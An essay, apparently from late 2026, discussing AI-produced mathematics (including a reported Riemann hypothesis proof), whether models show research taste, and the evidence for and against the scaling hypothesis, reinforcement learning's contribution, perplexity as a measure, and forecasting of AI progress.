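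This reading implies that solved problems should now lead to fewer new methods and less follow-up work than they used to. It is too early to measure this, but the first signs are mixed. Nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof from end to end. But Alpöge began the proof by building on an argument that OpenAI had published the same week, and Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the October release cited the new limit on primes. AI results can evidently lead to further results, but the medallists care more about whether they also lead to explanations that people can use.

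De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that gives people insight. By that definition, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis. This seems an unhelpful way to make the point, because thousands of published theorems that assumed the hypothesis no longer need to, whether or not anyone understands why it is true.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, then say it was never important once AI has done it. But he also writes, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they understand the ideas well enough to reconstruct them for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. On his view, we should expect AI to go on to do the other things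 critics say it cannot, including those in this dispute.

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) explicitly predicts that AI will before long be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians. Bessis and Baker therefore disagree about something observable, although AI might become creative in proving theorems well before it becomes creative in choosing definitions.

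Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, defends moving the goalposts. If someone invented a way to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they lowered its price. Proofs have become easy to produce, so mathematicians have to reconsider what they value. He adds that AI could help to explore and evaluate questions, but that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". His argument is about what mathematicians should value, not what machines can do, so it is compatible with Aaronson's complaint and doesn't show that models are unable to formulate problems. A model might still suggest a question that mathematicians come to care about, as a colleague can without deciding what matters to them.

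### Research taste

Mathematicians say someone has taste if they are good at telling which questions are worth pursuing. In October people began to discuss whether a model might have some. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an essay predicting that OpenAI would announce a demonstration of this with an internal model called Bel. According to the essay, OpenAI planned to let Bel work on a single problem from a mathematician's field, and Bel would then find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme by itself.

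There is some evidence of a more modest ability, which is to move from one known question to another without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked a research version of Claude in the summer to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude failed, but in the attempt it raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Nobody had asked it to improve this figure, which mathematicians had been raising for decades.

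The October release contains a similar case. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new theorems from the same release. Either a person or the model had to see that those theorems would be useful. If the model did, it went beyond answering the question it was given and formulated intermediate problems. But an intermediate problem comes with a test of its worth, which is whether it helps prove the main theorem.

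If Bel did what the essay predicts, it would choose among related questions without that help. The result would still be hard to interpret. A program can produce endless related questions by changing a dimension or dropping an assumption, and a strong prover could then answer many of them. Mathematicians would need to judge whether the questions were good, preferably without knowing who had asked them. A person would also have picked the first problem, and a good first problem may already point to most of the others.

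In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being only about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what would once have taken hours. Dynomight explains that doing mathematics also includes thinking of theorems and reorganising ideas to make them clear, and that AI is still bad at some parts of the job. A 50% gain means that the same work takes two-thirds as long, so if AI did its share instantly, that share was a third of the original work. This is one person's rough estimate from October, and it could change quickly. On Baker's view, the remaining two-thirds should soon shrink too, while Bessis would expect much of it to stay because it includes the search for the right definitions.

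## Whether scaling is what produces the three abilities

Baker expects AI to take over the rest of a mathematician's work fairly soon. If he is right, it may still be unclear whether developers achieved this by using more computation and data or by finding better ways to build and train models. People who believe in scaling think more computation and data would be enough.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak scaling hypothesis is only about falling loss, while their strong one adds that new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. Most defenders of scaling need only a milder version, in which cognitive ability grows as the loss falls, whether in jumps or smoothly. To get from falling loss to the three abilities, they need four premises:

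1. Loss on varied text keeps falling as developers scale up pre-training.
2. A model can't reach a very low loss without modelling whatever produced the text, including people's reasoning.
3. Training finds a unified model of this kind and not a patchwork of shortcuts.
4. That model includes strategic planning, concept recognition and problem formulation.

The best-known defence of scale is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs that relied on human knowledge did well for a while, then lost to general methods of search and learning that could use more computation. This is a good reason to favour methods that improve with computation, but it doesn't imply that predicting text will lead to intelligence. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that language models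 were a good example of his lesson, because they depend so heavily on human knowledge.

In 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed training compute as a "local unit of intelligence" for language models, valid only for comparing models of similar design, much as brain size might be for comparing species of early humans. Pre-training used more than 99.9% of that compute at the time, so he thought that it produced a model's intelligence and that later training mostly directed it. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the figure is out of date, but many people still hold this view.

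### Does the loss keep falling?

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite scaling laws for images, text and audio with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 15% with an exponent of 0.07 and about 55% with an exponent of 0.35. The premise is also easy to test, because it would be false if the loss stopped falling as compute grew.

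OpenAI's published losses don't refute the premise. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But the premise concerns what happens when developers scale up pre-training, and OpenAI may not have done much of that for GPT-5.2. The loss was lower for GPT-4.5, a larger model, and has been falling again since GPT-5.3. The similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are a bigger problem for anyone who thinks falling loss explains most of the progress, because OpenAI's models improved enormously during those three years.

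A shortage of text could also stop the loss from falling. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) note that nobody is producing another internet and that filtering a fixed collection of text can help only so much. Companies already train models on text that other models wrote. Patel and Han didn't test how well this works, and they have no particular reason to think that progress will stall.

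### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known argument for the second premise. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote him as saying that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. For example, a company's report might describe a price war and continue, "We therefore decided to". A model that can work out what a sensible manager would do is more likely to predict the next words than one that only knows how business reports usually sound.

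This argument is most convincing when the loss is close to its lowest possible value. Further from that limit, a change in loss is weak evidence of a change in any particular ability. Suppose predicting one token in 10,000 depends on seeing a good strategic move, and a model that learns to see such moves raises the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 90%. Its loss on them falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002. OpenAI's loss has fallen by nearly a thousand times as much since GPT-3.5. A model could reduce its loss that much by learning about names, spelling and style, and it could learn strategy with almost no visible change in its loss.

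The network that learned to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law is a counterexample to a simple version of the premise. A defender could reply that human writing is much more varied than orbits, so shortcuts that work for planets would fail somewhere in a large enough body of text. That is plausible, but the text also leaves things out. Gowers pointed out that published proofs omit the dead ends, and so do business plans. A model can learn from such plans what a good plan looks like without learning how anyone found it.

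Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning rejected the premise entirely in 2022, claiming that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. Mitchell quotes them in her Yale Review essay and agrees, for much the same reasons that she gives for jagged intelligence. But developers now also train models on images, and use reinforcement learning to let them act in software and learn from the results. Even if LeCun and Browning are right about models trained only on text, their claim may have little bearing on the models of 2026.

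### A unified model or a patchwork

Defenders of the third premise often appeal to simplicity. A model with a low loss on new text can't have memorised it, so they infer that training has found a simple description of the data, and that the simplest description of text about the world is a model of the world. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see gaps in both steps. There has been little research on how a network's complexity changes in training, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of it, because a rule with very few parameters can still fit almost anything. For example, the curve sin(ω*x*) has only one parameter, ω, but for some sets of points, however large, one can choose ω to make the curve positive or negative at each point in any pattern.

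The psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus are prominent critics of this premise. In 2022 Pinker agreed with Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis that huge training sets at best make up for the lack of a world model. He noted that children talk fairly well after three years, while GPT-3's training text ran to half a trillion words, which would take someone about 10,000 years to say without a break. He also considered the idea of general intelligence meaningless, because a strategy is only intelligent relative to a goal and an environment. He expected scaling to produce better and better gadgets.

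Pinker's comparison with children is good evidence that GPT-3 learned inefficiently, but weaker evidence about what it had learned. A model that learns slowly can still learn a general rule, as the small network that added numbers on a clock did. Pinker also doubted that GPT-3's larger successors would avoid the kinds of mistakes Marcus and Davis had found in it, which was too pessimistic. But he had added that avoiding them would not show that models were approaching general intelligence, so he doesn't have to change his mind about that.

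Sutskever defends the second premise, but Mitchell quotes him as saying in autumn 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and that this is a fundamental problem. A model with one unified picture of the world should be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases, so his remark is some evidence for a patchwork. Models could still generalise to some extent, though, and they might not always do it worse than people. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people on ARC-AGI-3. It did so only after an enormous amount of training, so Sutskever could still be right that a person learns more from the same experience.

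### Larger models on longer sums

Comparing models of different sizes on the same tasks is a more direct way to study scale. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The researchers could make each task harder by lengthening the input to as many as 500 items.

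A model's chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the input. If one ignores lucky guesses and assumes that the model always gets very short inputs right, its chance of success on *n* items is about

e^(−n/ν)

where ν measures how long an input the model can handle. For addition, ν was 26 in the smallest model and 364 in the largest. On these figures, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76% of the time.

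Larger models were more capable, but with diminishing returns. Across the five models, ν grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

An exponential decline would be expected if a model had the same chance of making a mistake on every number. That chance would be about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. All five models had probably learned to add, so the larger ones may just have applied the method more consistently. A short computer program can add a million numbers without becoming less accurate. The result is good evidence that scale makes models more reliable at a familiar procedure, but not that it gives them new concepts.

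Larger models' correct answers were no shorter, so in that sense the models were not more efficient. Each token also takes more computation in a larger model, about 47 times as much in the largest as in the smallest. Laber and colleagues suggest that answers did not get shorter because adding *n* numbers takes a certain number of steps however good you are at it, and because training rewards correct answers but not short ones. This kind of efficiency is different from Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency. For that kind, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models needed less text than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

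DeepSeek had trained all five models on answers from its much larger model R1, and the largest of the five came from a different family than the other four, so the models were also not independent products of scaling. Laber and colleagues don't know whether the results hold for other models or tasks.

### Did the abilities appear suddenly?

Much of the early evidence for the fourth premise came from abilities that larger models had and smaller ones seemed to lack. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent" and listed many examples, including logical argument and interpreting figures of speech. These jumps suggested that further scaling might produce almost anything, including the three abilities.

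A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *q*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁵. As *q* rises steadily, the score seems to jump:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
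|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden jumps disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image networks just by changing the scoring method.

This explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly, but the improvement is still real. A bank can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Gradual improvement even supports the milder version of the strong hypothesis, because a smooth curve makes prediction possible. Researchers have since fitted formulas that predict a model's average benchmark score from its loss or training compute.

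Those formulas predict capabilities, though, and nobody has one that predicts problem formulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76. People learned this only afterwards, and the models had also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that a loss of 0.76 is enough by itself.

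Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that it's unclear what a test of a cognitive ability measures in a language model. Psychologists can test whether apes understand what others know, because apes cooperate and compete, and an ape that does well on one such test tends to do well on others. There is no similar account of what language models need their abilities for. Someone who claims that scaling produces strategic planning would therefore have to justify the test they use, as well as predict how models will score on it.

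### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If pre-training provides the intelligence and later training only directs it, as Barak thought, then reinforcement learning should make a model better at using abilities it already has. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

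The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Suppose, for example, that on a test of 100 problems, a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, its average score rises from 4 to 54. With 256 attempts, the original model solves practically all of its 80 problems, while the trained model solves only 60. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable without teaching them new ways to reason.

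Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. One of the competitions used in such tests has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,000 random guesses would have about a 63% chance of finding the right answer. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained model kept its lead even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed to solve in every attempt.

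Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. They first taught a model several ways of transforming a string of letters, then trained it on problems that required two of them in a row. The model learned to combine transformations it hadn't seen together, and to apply more of them in a row than it had practised. It didn't learn this when they trained it to imitate correct solutions instead.

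These experiments used small models and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies now use. Laber and colleagues still describe the extent of reinforcement learning's contribution as debated, but the replies make it hard to argue that it never adds anything. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Harding and Sharadin's random program UNIFORM could write any proof by luck, but nobody would say it lacks only reliability.

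When a task has many steps, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability, even if no single step is new. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a 50-step argument about once in 70,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 99%, the model will complete the argument about 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning is less likely to help with problem formulation, which usually has no verifier.

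### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI and Anthropic had a related argument in late 2026 over how to measure progress. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. He suggested that they agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This fits his view that most other techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI should exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

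Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan also argued that companies could change the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a cap on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

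Comparing losses can mislead even when both models come from one company. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI began to split text into tokens differently with GPT-4o, and that its loss curve may not correct for this. Suppose a passage used to have 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. If a new method splits the same passage into 225 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage as well as before, the average becomes 1.00. The loss has risen by 11% although the model is no worse. A change like this could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Different companies also use different test sets, so Kaplan says one can compare only the slopes of their curves.

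Kaplan is right that loss alone is a poor measure of capability, and Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements. But Pachocki could explain the Sonnet figures by saying that the three models were about equally intelligent and that later training made better use of that intelligence. Anthropic's index can't rule this out, because it is also an average of test results. Neither loss nor the index measures how well a model forms concepts or chooses questions, so the argument matters more for deciding how to regulate AI than for deciding whether scaling produces the three abilities.

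Some evidence suggests that pre-training still matters a lot. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on the capability index. Anthropic may also have improved its later training, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from pre-training.

### Computation, algorithms and data

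Even within pre-training, loss can fall without more computation. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media, saying that computation is a worse guide to progress than outsiders assume. He added that capabilities could grow faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

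The figure supports only limited conclusions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest and strongest Claude models to have used more. Even 10^26 operations would be about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, so Anthropic's models are not small, though they may be more efficient than people thought.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that even models that never took the same tests can be compared. Using this scale, it estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need only a sixth as much computation to reach the same level a year later. If that rate held for two years, 10^26 operations in December 2026 would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10^27 would have in December 2024. Capability would then rise steeply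 over time even if nobody used any more computation.

Patel and Han got a much lower figure. They trained small models with every combination of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient, which is slightly less than a doubling each year. At Ho and colleagues' rate, training would have become almost 47,000 times as efficient over the same period.

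Part of the difference is probably that Ho and colleagues compared finished models, which also benefit from later training, while Patel and Han tested only pre-training. Scale also matters, because some improvements are worth more in larger models, and Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times less than 10^26. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale.

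When two causes depend on each other like this, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a new design and 100 times as much computation have the following effects on a capability score:

| | Original computation | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 0 | 3 |
| New design | 1 | 10 |

The score rises from 0 to 10 when developers add computation and change the design. If they add the computation first, it contributes 3 points and the new design 7. If they change the design first, that contributes 1 point and the computation 9. Computation therefore accounts for either 30% or 90% of the gain, depending on which change comes first.

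Patel and Han think this describes much of what happened. In their view, better designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, since many things break as networks grow. Researchers also need computation to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas on real models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that doubled its computation and used the extra for experiments might get better models without larger training runs, and it isn't obvious whether to call that scaling.

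Outsiders can't easily find out what happened inside the companies. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

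Public data at least show that progress comes from more than larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer. Some of that gain still comes from scaling test-time compute and reinforcement learning, but the four premises are about pre-training.

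Sudden jumps are no easier to explain. When Anthropic's models improved unusually fast over three months, the writer Benjamin Todd listed several possible reasons in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, used a much bigger training run, or taught its models general skills that helped with many tasks. AI might also have been speeding up Anthropic's research, though Todd doubted this. Each explanation implies something different about the next model, but all of them fit the scores he had.

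### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI in an article titled *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

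This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that models will soon stop improving, and it should make critics more careful about naming things that AI can't do. It is much weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis. Most of the forecasts were about benchmark scores, revenue and other things that are easy to count, so they were forecasts about capability and its effects. They also didn't separate progress due to scale from progress due to better algorithms. If forecasters had a good idea of how much computation companies would use and still expected too little progress, they may well have underestimated how much algorithms would improve.
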